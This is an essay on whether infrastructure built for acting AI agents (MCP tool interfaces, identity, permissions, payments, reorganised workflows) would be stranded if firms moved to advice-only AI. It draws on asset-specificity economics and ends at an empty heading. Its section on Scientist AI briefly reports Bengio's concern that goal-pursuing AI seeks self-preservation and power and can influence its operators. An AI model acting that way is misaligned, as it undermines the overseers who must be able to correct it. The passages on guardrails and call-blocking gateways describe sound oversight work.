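# Infrastructure built for AI that acts on its own, and whether an advice-only AI could use it

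## What has been built for AI that acts, and what advice-only AI is

An AI agent chooses steps and carries them out through tools, with limited human direction. Since 2024 companies have been building infrastructure for agents: software interfaces to other programs, ways to prove whom an agent works for, limits on what it may do, payment methods, and new divisions of labour inside firms. An AI that only gave advice would have no obvious use for some of this. How much might go unused, and which parts, matters to anyone who thinks AI should stop acting on its own, because the money already spent could become a reason not to change course.

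*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots by their contact with the outside world. A chatbot interacts only with its user, while an agent also interacts with, for example, a flight-booking site. The paper's example of an agent is OpenAI's Operator, which could compare products in a web browser and buy them. Unlike ordinary programs such as sorting routines, agents can also work from instructions that leave much unspecified.

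Agency comes in degrees, though. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, says agency depends on how far a system pursues goals, how intelligent it is, and its affordances, meaning the range of actions open to it. Its extreme case is a person with locked-in syndrome, who is perhaps very intelligent but cannot act on the world at all.

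An advice-only AI answers, predicts or recommends, but does not itself carry out actions. It may be very intelligent, but it has few ways to affect the world directly. By this definition, a firm could make one now by switching off an ordinary chatbot's tools. That would not satisfy Bengio and his co-authors, who worry about the goals a system may have picked up in training and note that even an AI shut inside a sealed computer can influence its operators. But what happens to the interfaces and payment systems depends on whether the AI acts.

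A delegated action is an action that software takes on the authority of a person or firm. The software doesn't have to be AI. For example, a standing order at a bank pays the rent each month on the account holder's authority, without any judgement being exercised.

### Three ways to reorder a machine part

Suppose a firm has to reorder a machine part costing 480 dollars. Software must find the part, compare offers, get approval, place the order and pay. Finding and comparing only gather information, so a mistake there produces a bad recommendation that somebody may still catch. Approval comes between those steps and the last two, ordering and paying, which bind the firm. A mistake in either of those means a part to send back and money to recover.

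The firm can divide the errand between AI, people and ordinary code in three ways.

If the AI decides and acts, a manager types a request for the part. The AI then searches the catalogues, chooses a supplier, asks for approval if the firm requires it, places the order and pays.

If the AI only advises, it gives an employee a ranked list of offers with reasons. The employee picks one and fills in the order form. The AI never interacts with the supplier's system.

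When the AI advises and a conventional program acts within fixed rules, the AI produces the same ranked list but sends it to the program. Suppose the firm's rules allow purchases of up to 500 dollars from approved suppliers. If the AI's top choice meets both conditions, the program orders and pays. Otherwise, it sends the case to a manager. The AI cannot spend money itself, and anyone at the firm can read the code that does.

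| Step | AI decides and acts | AI advises, a person acts | AI advises, a fixed program acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the part | AI searches suppliers' catalogues | Employee or search program collects offers | Program collects offers |
| Compare offers | AI | AI ranks, employee judges | AI ranks |
| Approve | Manager, or a limit the firm has set | Employee or manager | Rules, with a manager for exceptions |
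| Order | AI | Employee | Program |
| Pay | AI | Employee | Program |

The table's columns are less separate in practice than they look. If the firm's rules are so loose that the program does whatever the AI recommends, and the outcome goes straight back to the AI to inform its next recommendation, then the firm has built an agent. Bengio and his co-authors warn that their own proposal could be misused this way, because someone could turn a non-agentic AI into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and continuously feeding it the observations that follow from each action. A manager who approves every recommendation without reading it creates nearly the same arrangement. The fixed program is therefore a separate arrangement only if its rules sometimes block what the AI recommends.

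### Five kinds of asset

Companies have built roughly five kinds of infrastructure for AI that acts. Tool interfaces let an AI system send other software a structured request, known as a tool call, either to return data (such as whether a part is in stock) or to do something (such as order the part). Identity systems establish which software is calling and which person or firm it acts for. Permission systems set what the caller may do, up to what amount and for how long, and when it must stop and wait for a human. Payment systems let software pay from the firm's account while giving the seller and the bank evidence that the firm agreed to the purchase. Reorganised workflows are changes in who does what inside a company, as when a purchasing department stops typing in routine orders and checks only the unusual ones. These workflows consist mostly of job descriptions and habits, while the other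 four kinds consist mostly of software and shared technical standards.

Much of the writing on the subject uses a related term, agent infrastructure. Chan and colleagues define it as "technical systems and shared protocols external to agents" that are meant to shape how agents interact with their surroundings and affect them. This excludes training a model to behave better, which changes the model itself. They compare such training to driving lessons, and agent infrastructure to traffic lights, roundabouts and emergency lanes.

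They give it three functions. Attribution ties actions and other information to particular agents, users or other parties. It includes linking an agent to a legal identity, certifying claims about the agent (such as which tools it can reach), and giving each running copy an ID. Interaction covers how agents deal with others, and includes channels that keep agent traffic apart from a website's other traffic, oversight layers that let a user step in, protocols for messages between agents, and devices that hold agents to their commitments. Response covers what happens when something goes wrong, chiefly reporting incidents and undoing actions. For the machine part, attribution lets the supplier see which firm is answerable for the order, an oversight layer lets the manager stop it, and a rollback cancels it if the part turns out to be the wrong size.

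The two lists overlap only partly. Identity and permission systems clearly meet the definition. Tools are a less clear case. Chan and colleagues treat them as part of the environment an agent works in, so a supplier's ordinary catalogue interface would not count, but an interface reserved for agents would. Their table of nine types has no separate entry for payments, and the way a firm divides its work is not a technical system. Neither list includes memory systems or cloud computing, which an agent needs to run.

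Chan and colleagues were also mostly describing things that researchers and developers might build, and they call their catalogue an incomplete set of research directions. It is a good guide to what agents might need from the world around them, but it doesn't reliably show what firms have paid for.

### Scientist AI

The best-known proposal for an advice-only AI is Scientist AI, which Bengio and his co-authors described in a 2025 paper. LawZero, a Montréal non-profit that Bengio launched in June 2025, is trying to build it. The AI would be trained to explain and predict without having goals of its own. Bengio thinks the danger comes from goals, because a capable system pursuing almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and gain power. Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* compares such an AI to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. The three main uses proposed in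 the 2025 paper are helping human scientists, checking the actions that AI agents propose, and helping researchers build more powerful AI safely. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal mathematical version of the design, in which a "Predictor" estimates the probability that statements are true and separate, readable code handles any action.

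LawZero started with about 30 million US dollars. By August 2025, after a grant from the Gates Foundation, its total was more than 35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. In February 2026 Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). On 16 September 2026 they announced funding of up to 300 million Canadian dollars, which LawZero (2026) plans to spend on researchers, computing capacity in Canada and an office in Berlin. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, a Polish news report, gives the split as 150 million Canadian dollars from Canada and 100 million euros from Germany, which it converts to over 160 million Canadian dollars.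 Some coverage treated the 300 million maximum as a guaranteed amount, including BetaKit, which wrote that LawZero had "secured" it.

None of this has yet produced something a purchasing department could use. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* describes the first use as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI system's action will cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The systems it would monitor include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

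If Scientist AI spends its early years checking what agents do, as planned, the agents will still call tools and pay for things, and the infrastructure built for them will stay useful. But Bengio's supporters hope for more than that. In LawZero's announcement, Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, called the model "an alternative to potentially uncontrollable autonomous AI agents". The existing assets are at risk only if a firm takes away its AI's power to act and keeps the AI as an adviser.

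### Stranded or reusable

On a pessimistic view, the interfaces, identities, permissions, payment systems and new workflows work only with AI that acts. Replacing it with advice-only AI would leave them stranded, worth far less than their owners expected because they would no longer be used. Companies can foresee this loss, which discourages them from switching even if they come to believe that advice-only AI is safer.

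Some items in Chan and colleagues' catalogue fit this view well. Protocols for messages between agents, and commitment devices, which hold agents to agreements, are of little use without agents. Chan and colleagues add that commitment devices are most useful once agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements, so anybody who builds them early is betting that agents will become more capable. Reorganised workflows could cause a different problem for an advice-only AI. If a firm has moved its purchasing staff to other jobs, an AI that recommends a supplier will have nobody in that role to place the order.

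The rival view is that firms could reuse much of the investment. Suppose a supplier's system receives an order for one part at 480 dollars, with proof of who is buying and a means of payment. The system may work the same way whether an AI or a fixed program sent the order, provided the message has the right form and the proof is valid. Chan and colleagues say that agent infrastructure may be new or may extend existing systems. They point out that banks and many other online services already make users log in, so an agent's actions there are by default attributable to the user. Their traffic analogy also supports the rival view, since traffic lights serve human drivers as well as driverless cars, although a lane reserved for driverless cars would not.

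Bengio and his co-authors don't want to scrap the infrastructure built for agents either. In 2025 they expected their system to work alongside agents, and in the 2026 paper Bengio and colleagues state that their safety guarantees do not rule out using the Predictor as part of an agentic system. Both statements are about what a design would permit, and they don't cover what a company would pay to connect such a system to the software it already owns.

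So the disagreement is partly about the assets and partly about which arrangement replaces the agent. A fixed program that places orders still needs an interface to the supplier, an identity, a spending limit and a way to pay, but an employee who orders by hand on the supplier's website may need none of the software versions of these. Someone could consistently hold the pessimistic view about a switch to human buyers and the rival view about a switch to fixed programs.

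The pessimistic claim's point about discouragement needs its own evidence, because firms can have other reasons to keep using agents. A company that refuses to switch to advice-only AI may be protecting what it spent on connecting its AI to suppliers, or it may not want an employee to spend ten minutes on every $480 part. Its refusal would look the same from the outside in either case.

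## Economic theory: when an asset is worth little outside one use

Since the 1970s, economists have studied what happens when a company pays for an asset that is valuable to one customer, or alongside one product, and worth much less elsewhere. Most of them wanted to explain other things, such as why a carmaker buys its supplier, but their definitions help here because they distinguish an asset built for one use from an asset that has only one use.

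### Assets that fit one use

In 1986 the economist David Teece asked why firms that invent a product often earn less from it than the firms that follow them. The British company EMI, for example, brought its CAT scanner to the United States in 1973 and had left the business by the eighth year. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the 1986 article, Teece argues that part of the reason is that an invention rarely makes money alone. It needs what he calls complementary assets, such as factories, repair shops and distributors, which the inventor may not own.

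Teece sorts complementary assets by how they and the innovation they support depend on each other. Generic assets serve many purposes and need no tailoring to the innovation. A running-shoe factory is mostly generic, because its equipment is ordinary apart from the molds for the soles. The dependence runs one way for specialized assets and both ways for co-specialized assets. When Mazda introduced the rotary engine, its cars needed repair shops that could handle the engine, and those shops needed the cars.

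Evidence that agents rely heavily on an asset doesn't show that the asset would be stranded without them. Container ships needed trucks to carry the containers inland, but truckers needed the ships much less, because they could cheaply convert a truck from containers to flatbed loads. If container shipping had failed, the truckers would have lost little. Similarly, an agent that reorders machine parts is useless without suppliers' catalogues, but suppliers would keep their catalogues if every agent disappeared.

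Williamson (1988), in *The Logic of Economic Organization*, defines asset specificity more generally, by how far an owner can redeploy an asset "to alternative uses and by alternative users without sacrifice of productive value". The harder this is, the more specific the asset. A study of rail transport by Thomas Palay illustrates the difference between other uses and other users. Railways carried car parts in oversized wagons, with racks to hold the parts in place. Any carmaker could use the wagons with no loss of value, but a rack made for one carmaker was useless to another. The railways at first owned both, but after problems developed over the racks, the shippers came to own most of them. Williamson concludes that economists must distinguish assets specific to an industry from assets specific to a firm.

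A tool interface that follows a shared standard is like the wagon because any company's agent can call it, while a permission system written around one vendor's agent is more like the rack. But the wagon keeps its value only while some carmaker ships parts by rail. If nobody used AI that acts, an interface that only agents could call would be worthless, no matter how many companies had adopted the standard.

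### The printing press and its quasi-rent

A quasi-rent is an asset's value in its present use minus its value in its next-best use. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, explain it with a printing press. A publisher pays the owner of the press 5,500 dollars a day. Running the press costs the owner 1,500 dollars a day, and moving it elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of 1,000 dollars a day. The quasi-rent is therefore 5,500 − 1,500 − 1,000 = 3,000 dollars a day.

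Suppose a second publisher would pay up to 3,500 dollars a day for the press where it stands. Once the owner has installed the press, the first publisher can go back on the deal and insist on paying only just over 3,500. The owner has no better alternative, so the first publisher captures nearly 2,000 dollars a day of the quasi-rent. Without the second publisher, the first could take the whole 3,000.

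The owner also needs 4,000 dollars a day to recover the cost of the press, which is why 5,500 is the break-even price, but neither calculation includes that 4,000. Klein and his co-authors say the owner would keep the press running for as little as 1,500 dollars, the operating cost. By their own figures, the floor is 2,500, because below that the owner would do better to move the press. Either way, the owner will keep printing at prices too low to recover the original investment.

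Klein and his co-authors were worried about cheating. They argued that firms protect themselves by signing long contracts, buying the other party, or making less specific investments to avoid being "locked in". But the quasi-rent also measures what an owner loses when a use ends. If a firm stops letting its AI pay for things, the payment system's owner loses the quasi-rent even though nobody cheated.

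The two dangers call for different precautions. A firm that fears a price rise from its AI vendor can choose open standards, so that it could move to another vendor's agent. But open standards do not protect the firm if regulators or insurers turn against agents in general.

A footnote in the same paper explains why newspaper publishers generally own their presses while book publishers generally don't. A newspaper must come out on time in one place, so it depends on a press nearby. Book publishers plan further ahead and are under less time pressure, so they can use a press anywhere in the United States. Much of the specificity therefore comes from the deadline rather than the machinery. Likewise, a payment system that works at three in the morning with nobody watching is specific to AI agents only if no other software has to make purchases at that hour.

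Assets can often be moved to another use, but at a cost. Benjamin Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, gives the example of Fisher Body, which in 1919 greatly expanded its capacity to make car bodies for General Motors. If General Motors had stopped buying, Fisher could not have switched that capacity to other carmakers immediately and without cost. A measure of stranding therefore needs to include the cost of adapting an asset as well as its value afterwards.

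### Practices that raise each other's value

The reorganised workflows fit these categories less well than machines do, because a new division of labour is valuable only in combination with other things. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) modelled this kind of combination in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* to explain why manufacturers were moving from mass production to flexible production of many goods, and why they changed their equipment, organisation and strategy together.

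The idea behind the model is complementarity, which means that doing more of one thing raises the gain from doing more of another. For two yes-or-no choices it comes down to a comparison. Write V(x, y) for the firm's yearly profit, where x is 1 if the firm uses an agent for purchasing and y is 1 if it has reorganised the purchasing department around one. The choices are complements if

V(1, 1) − V(0, 1) > V(1, 0) − V(0, 0),

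so that the agent adds more in the reorganised department than in the old one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm's profit is 0 if it neither adopts the agent nor reorganises the department, 20 if it only adopts the agent, −30 if it only reorganises (because nobody is left to place orders) and 60 if it does both. The agent adds 90 in the reorganised department and only 20 in the old one. If the firm does both and then withdraws the agent, its profit falls from 60 to −30, and it must also undo the reorganisation to get back to 0. An outsider who counted only the price of the software would think the firm stubborn for keeping the agent.

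Milgrom and Roberts' method doesn't require smooth functions or the usual assumption of diminishing returns, so it suits choices like these, which a firm can't easily carry out only partway.

Complementarity also makes it harder to estimate what any one practice adds when firms adopt practices in clusters. Peter Klein's *Athey on Organizational Complementarities* (2007) describes a paper on this problem by the economists Susan Athey and Scott Stern. If almost every firm that has an agent has also rearranged its staff, comparing those firms with firms that have done neither gives only the combined value of the two changes.

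Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, apply similar reasoning to whole economies. A general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine or the semiconductor, spreads into many industries, keeps improving, and makes invention more worthwhile for the firms that use it. Their inventions enlarge the market for the technology, which gives its makers a reason to improve it further. No firm takes full account of how its investment benefits others, so firms tend to invest too little and too late.

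Whether this supports the pessimistic view depends on what counts as the general-purpose technology. If it is AI that acts, then withdrawing it threatens everything firms built to go with it. If it is AI that predicts and ranks, then acting is one application among several, and a firm's cleaned-up product data and searchable catalogues remain useful. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory works with either definition, so it can't settle the question.

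In at least one case, reorganised work outlasted the technology that prompted it. Early steam engines were large and stationary, so a manufacturer who wanted steam power had to gather workers under one roof and drive the machines by belts from a single source. The economist Axel Leijonhufvud points out in *Capitalism and the Factory System* that small electric motors removed that reason for large workplaces some 150 years later, yet the factory system survived. He argues that power had never been the only reason for factories. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because electric motors still drove the machines, whereas an advice-only AI would leave part of the agent's work to somebody else.

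### The share of value that a firm keeps

These ideas lead to a simple measure. Let a be the yearly value of an asset to a firm whose AI acts. Let p be its yearly value if the AI only gives advice, and c the yearly cost of adapting it, with any one-off expense spread over the asset's life. Then

share kept = max(p − c, 0) / a.

The rest, a − max(p − c, 0), is stranded. The formula takes the larger of p − c and zero because a firm would switch the asset off rather than pay 5 to adapt it and then earn 3. When advice-only AI is the asset's next-best use, the stranded value is its quasi-rent. If the firm could do better by selling the asset or using it for something else, the formula overstates the loss.

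The table applies the formula to an imaginary firm, using illustrative numbers in thousands of dollars a year. The firm's read interfaces only return information, such as prices and stock levels. A credential is data that proves who a caller is or what it may do. Some of the firm's credentials let software pay without a person present. After the switch, employees would place most orders and a fixed program would place a few routine ones.

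| Asset | a | p | c | Kept | Lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read interfaces | 100 | 90 | 5 | 85 | 15 | 85% |
| Identity and permissions | 60 | 35 | 5 | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Payment credentials for unattended purchases | 40 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 35 | 12.5% |
| Reorganised workflows | 200 | 90 | 40 | 50 | 150 | 25% |
| Total | 400 | 225 | 55 | 170 | 230 | 42.5% |

The firm keeps 170 of 400, or 42.5 percent, but no single asset keeps close to that share. The read interfaces keep almost all their value, while the payment credentials lose nearly all of theirs. The credentials account for only 35 of the 230 lost because they were worth little to begin with, whereas the workflows account for 150. A debate about payment systems would therefore overlook most of the loss in a firm like this one.

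Adding up the rows assumes that each asset's value is independent of the others, which is doubtful because the assets complement one another. Suppose adapting the payment credentials cost 12 a year instead of 5. They would earn only 10, so the firm would drop them, and the rows would show a further loss of only 5. But the fixed program would then have no way to pay, and employees would have to take over its orders as well. If that cut p for the workflows from 90 to 60, the firm would keep 20 there instead of 50, and the total kept would fall to 135, or about 34 percent. Anyone applying the formula to a real firm should therefore specify the whole replacement arrangement before estimating the rows.

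### Money already spent

Suppose the firm spent 1,000 to build all this. That money is gone whether or not the firm switches. Over the next year, its assets are worth 400 if it keeps its agents and 170 if it gives them up. The difference is 230 however much the firm spent on building. The same reasoning applies to the printing press owner's 4,000 dollars a day.

Williamson (2009) argues in *Transaction Cost Economics* that even a large cost affects the choice between ways of doing business only if it differs between them.

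The pessimistic view should therefore be that a rational firm refuses to switch because it would lose 230 a year, not because it spent 1,000. The past spending matters only indirectly, since without it the firm would not own assets worth 400 today. Managers may also behave less rationally. Some will defend a project because they once approved it, and a write-off looks bad in the accounts even when it takes no cash out of the business. If firms hesitate for these reasons, a change of management could solve the problem, but it would not remove a real loss of 230 a year.

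The loss continues only as long as the assets would have lasted. Suppose the firm must rebuild its interfaces, identity system and payment credentials in two years anyway, and its workflows have five years left. Ignoring interest, switching now costs 2 × (15 + 30 + 35) = 160 on the software and 5 × 150 = 750 on the workflows, for a total of 910. If every asset lasted five years, the total would be 1,150. If the software needed rebuilding next month, the 160 would fall to almost nothing. Software that ages quickly therefore gives a firm frequent chances to change course cheaply, but habits and job descriptions may not.

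A firm that has not yet invested loses less by choosing advice-only AI. It has nothing to adapt, so it avoids the 55 a year in adaptation costs, but it must count the full cost of building either system. Suppose its building costs, spread over the systems' lives, would be 160 a year for acting AI and 60 for advice-only AI, which could leave out unattended payment and most of the retraining. Acting AI would then be worth 400 − 160 = 240 a year, and advice-only AI 225 − 60 = 165. This firm would lose 75 a year by choosing advice-only AI, compared with 230 for one that has already built its systems.

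Newcomers have some reason to hold back in any case. Teece describes how an industry at first tries out many competing designs, using general-purpose equipment, until one design wins. Even then, producers are cautious about committing to specialized equipment because they can't reverse the investment. De Havilland committed early, putting its Comet airliner into production several years before Boeing introduced the 707. The Comet's design had technical and commercial flaws, and De Havilland could not convert to the Boeing design that later became dominant. Firms unsure whether AI will go on acting for them have a similar reason to buy what they could use either way.

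A yearly cost might fall only on AI that acts, such as an insurance premium, a legal duty to keep records, or the expected cost of mistakes. If an agent has a one-in-fifty chance each year of causing a loss of 10,000, the expected cost is 200 a year. This figure should include only the extra cost compared with advice, because people and fixed programs also order the wrong part sometimes. A cost of 200 is enough to put off the newcomer, who gives up only 75 by choosing advice, but not the established firm, which would lose 230 by switching. At one in forty, the expected cost rises to 250, and the established firm should switch to advice as well.

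On these numbers, any cost between 75 and 230 changes what new firms build but does not affect firms that have already invested. A rule or premium can therefore have a large effect if it arrives early, when few firms have invested, even at a level that would achieve little a few years later. It would also have more effect when existing systems are due for replacement.

### One firm switching and an industry switching

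The analysis so far covers a firm that switches alone while its suppliers and competitors carry on as before. If they switched too, the firm's own a, p and c would change, and not all in the same direction.

A firm that switches from agents to a fixed program could lose more if other firms give up agents too. While others still use agents, suppliers have a reason to maintain the interfaces that agents call, and the firm can keep using them. If every customer gives up agents, suppliers may stop accepting the credentials that agents used. If that lowers p for identity and permissions from 35 to 15, the firm keeps 10 there instead of 30, and 150 overall. The firm would also find it harder to sell or rent its assets, because the other users mentioned in Williamson's definition would be gone too.

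Adapting the workflows would also cost less if thousands of firms needed a program that places orders on an AI's advice. Software companies would write it once and sell it to all of them, and consultants would learn how to rearrange a purchasing department around it. If this cut the cost from 40 to 10, the firm would keep 80 on the workflows instead of 50, and 200 overall.

Part of the 230 that a firm loses by switching alone may be orders that go to rivals whose agents work faster. Suppose those orders account for 50. If all the firms switch together, none of them loses orders this way, so the cost to each falls to 180. Suppose also that mistakes and insurance cost each firm 200 a year as long as it uses agents. A firm that switches alone saves 200 and loses 230, so it is right to keep its agents, even though every firm would be 20 better off if they all switched.

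A shared rule, or an insurer that raised prices for everyone at once, could get firms out of this position. For the same reason, a survey of individual firms might mislead. Managers who say that giving up agents would be too expensive are probably assuming that their competitors keep theirs, so even a correct answer could be a poor estimate of what a general switch would cost. The estimate could be too high or too low, because suppliers might drop the interfaces, as in the first example.

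Firms in different industries also depend on one another. A bank may find it easy to stop using agents itself but still serve merchants whose customers use them. The relevant group is therefore everyone on the same interface or payment network, which may not match any industry or country that a regulator could reach.

### Where the theory runs out

Economists have long complained that appeals to transaction costs, the costs of making and enforcing deals, can explain anything after the fact, and Williamson concedes that they once earned a "well deserved bad name" for that reason. Asset specificity can be misused in the same way, by claiming that assets were specific if firms kept their agents and not specific if they switched. An explanation based on asset specificity can be tested only if someone estimates p and c before the firms decide.

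Even then, specificity may not explain what firms do. Ronald Coase, who founded this line of research in 1937, rejected specificity as an explanation when he studied the American car industry in the 1930s. General Motors had bought Fisher Body, supposedly because the body plants were so specific, yet A. O. Smith supplied frames to the major carmakers under ordinary contracts. Williamson replied that frames probably required less investment tied to one carmaker than body panels did, but he called this a conjecture that would take more detailed evidence about the two cases to confirm. The studies by others that he cites broadly support the theory, but they are about how firms organise their dealings with each other, not whether firms will give up a technology.

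No evidence supports the numbers in the table, and the result is sensitive to them. If p for the workflows were 150 instead of 90, the firm would keep 230 of its 400, or 57.5 percent. If it were 40, adapting the workflows would gain nothing and the firm would keep 120, or 30 percent. The value of p for the workflows is also the hardest to estimate, because it depends on whether the people who used to place the orders still work at the firm.

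## The specifications of tool interfaces: what they require of the caller

The 85 percent of value that the imaginary firm kept from its read interfaces was an assumption. Published specifications can't supply the real figure because they contain no prices. They do set out what a program must send to get an answer, and that is enough to check whether anything breaks when the caller is an application that a person operates, or a fixed program acting on an AI's advice.

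An interface can pass the test and still suit some callers badly, because its designers were designing for a different kind of caller. The format's requirements and the designers' expectations should therefore be treated as separate evidence.

The main example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 so that any AI application could connect to any outside tool in the same way. Model Context Protocol (2026), the 28 July announcement of the current version, reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of MCP's main software kits.

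### One purchase, message by message

MCP involves three pieces of software. The host is the application the user sees, such as a chatbot. Inside it, a client handles the connection to a server, which belongs to the outside service (here, the machine-part supplier). The client and server exchange messages in JSON, a text format made of named fields and values. The language model picks a tool, but the client, which is ordinary code, sends the request to the server and returns the reply to the model.

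Until July 2026, a Model Context Protocol client had to open the connection with a handshake, and a server could tie later calls to a session. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records the removal of both. Each request now carries the protocol version, the optional features the caller supports and, normally, the name of the calling software. Each request also carries credentials.

The client usually begins by sending `tools/list`, and the server returns its catalogue of tools. One entry might look like this (the tool and the part are invented, but the format is the protocol's):

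```json
{
  "name": "search_parts",
  "description": "Find a part by number. Returns price and stock.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "part_number": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["part_number"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

The input schema defines the arguments that the tool accepts. To search, the client sends a tool call:

```json
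{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": { "name": "purchasing-app", "version": "1.0" },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} }
    },
    "name": "search_parts",
    "arguments": { "part_number": "BRG-204" }
  }
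}
```

The server replies under the same `id`, once in words and once as data:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "BRG-204: 480 USD, in stock" }],
    "structuredContent": { "sku": "BRG-204", "price_usd": 480, "in_stock": true },
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

Ordering takes more calls. The designers' own shopping example, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), starts with a `create_basket` tool that returns an identifier, which the caller must include when it adds an item. Suppose the supplier also offers a `place_order` tool and wants a confirmation before charging anyone. The first call to `place_order` then comes back with the result type `input_required` and a question, such as whether to order one BRG-204 for 480 dollars. The client puts the question to the user and repeats the call under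 a new `id`, with the answer attached (the metadata is the same as before, so it is left out here):

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 6,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "place_order",
    "arguments": { "basket_id": "bsk_a1b2c3" },
    "inputResponses": {
      "confirm_order": { "action": "accept", "content": { "confirm": true } }
    },
    "requestState": "b3JkZXItNQ"
  }
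}
```

The last field returns a marker that the server sent with its question, so the server can resume where it stopped. It then places the order and replies with an order number.

### Changing the caller

No required field in these messages states whether an AI, an employee or a rule chose the call. The calling software's name is self-reported, and the Model Context Protocol's schema reference advises servers not to change their behaviour because of it or rely on it for security. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, a study of published servers, likewise notes that servers have no information about which clients or models are using them and offer everyone the same tools. A supplier's server would therefore process the order above in the same way if an employee had clicked a button or a fixed program had applied its 500-dollar rule.

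A person can also be the caller. In January 2026 Model Context Protocol (2026) introduced MCP Apps, an extension that lets a server display an interactive screen inside a conversation. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Patterns* describes a shopping cart with a tool for changing quantities. The developer hides the tool from the model and lets only the on-screen cart call it. When the user clicks, the screen sends the call through the same protocol. The protocol's designers still expected the model to be "seeing what users do and responding accordingly", which is close to the arrangement in which the AI advises and a person acts.

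But this marking gives the supplier little protection, and cannot by itself block orders chosen by an AI. By default, both the model and the screen may call a tool. According to the Model Context Protocol's Python documentation, the host is responsible for hiding a marked tool, and the server still lists it as usual.

Two optional features do depend on who is calling. Sampling lets a server ask the caller's own language model to write something, so a fixed program with no model can't support it. The maintainers deprecated sampling in July 2026, so it will keep working for at least twelve months but new software shouldn't adopt it. The other feature is elicitation, the mechanism behind the confirmation question. If a server needs it and the client has not declared that it can put questions to a user, the server returns an error and the order isn't placed. This could stop a fixed program that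 runs at night, but it would also stop an unattended agent, because neither has a person there to answer. The firm could have its program fill in the answer whenever an order meets the rules, since the message contains no proof that a person gave it, although the supplier presumably wanted a person to answer.

### Tools, resources and prompts

Model Context Protocol (2026) sorts what a server can offer by who decides to use it. The user chooses prompts, which are templates, such as one offered in a menu for reordering a part. The application chooses resources, which are data it attaches for the model to read, such as a supplier's price list. The model chooses tools, which the specification describes as functions for taking actions.

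Resources suit an advice-only AI well, because the application picks the data and the AI only reads it. But when Microsoft researchers launched and inspected 1,470 servers from two public registries, only 112 (7.6 percent) listed any resources. The researchers suspect that developers hold back partly because the specification gives little guidance on when an application should fetch a resource or how the model should receive it.

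Most of the information an advice-only AI would need is therefore available only through tools. The AI could still get it without calling the tools itself, because "model-controlled" describes how the designers expect tools to be used, not a requirement. According to the tools page, developers may expose tools in any way that suits them, and the protocol "does not mandate any specific user interaction model". For example, a firm's purchasing program could call `search_parts` on a schedule and give the AI the results.

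A firm might also let the AI choose its own searches, so long as it uses only read tools, which just return information. `place_order` is an action tool because it changes something outside the AI system. Even a read tool reveals to the supplier which part the firm needs, and a careless query could reveal much more. The designers recommend showing users what a call contains before it is sent, so that private data doesn't leak.

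### Labels for tools that change things

A server can label its tools to help the caller tell them apart. The table gives three of these labels, with values an honest supplier might choose.

| Label | Meaning when true | If the supplier leaves it out | `search_parts` | `place_order` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | True | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy or overwrite something | True | Does not apply | Arguably false |
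| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Does not apply | True if the supplier ignores repeat orders for a basket |

The defaults are cautious. A client should assume that an unlabelled tool can alter things and may do damage.

The schema contrasts destructive tools with tools that make only additive updates. An order adds a record without erasing anything, so a supplier could fairly label `place_order` non-destructive, even though calling it commits the firm to paying 480 dollars. Only `readOnlyHint` reliably separates advice from action, and a firm that wanted its AI to stop acting could hide every tool without that label.

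That filter would be only as reliable as the labels. The schema defines them all as hints, which may not describe a tool faithfully, and clients must distrust the labels unless they trust the server. A careless supplier could mark a tool that reserves stock as read-only. For important suppliers, the firm would do better to write its own list of permitted tools.

### The right to refuse a call

The tools page says that a person "SHOULD" always be able to deny a call, which in a technical specification is a strong recommendation that developers may depart from for good reason. The overview says that hosts must obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but this "must" is in lower case, and under the overview's own rule such words carry their formal meaning only in capitals. The overview also states that the protocol cannot enforce these principles. A host that orders parts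 without asking anybody ignores the designers' advice, but its messages are still valid under the protocol.

Products differ in how often they require the user's permission. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT users can choose whether connected apps need permission every time, before making changes, or only before important changes, and administrators control the defaults for business accounts. A company could move some way towards advice-only AI by requiring permission every time. The tool interface would stay the same, but employees would approve each order instead of seeing only the result.

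The current version also makes it easier for a firm to block calls centrally. Each web request now carries the tool's name in its header, where a gateway (a program that routes the firm's outgoing traffic) can read it without opening the message. The gateway could allow `search_parts` and block `place_order`. A supplier can also mark certain arguments to appear in the header. If `place_order` took the total in whole dollars and the supplier marked that argument, the gateway could block any order above $500, and the server would reject a request whose header didn't match its contents. These features are meant for routing traffic, but they would let a firm apply fixed rules without building a new connection to each supplier.

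### Other interfaces for software callers

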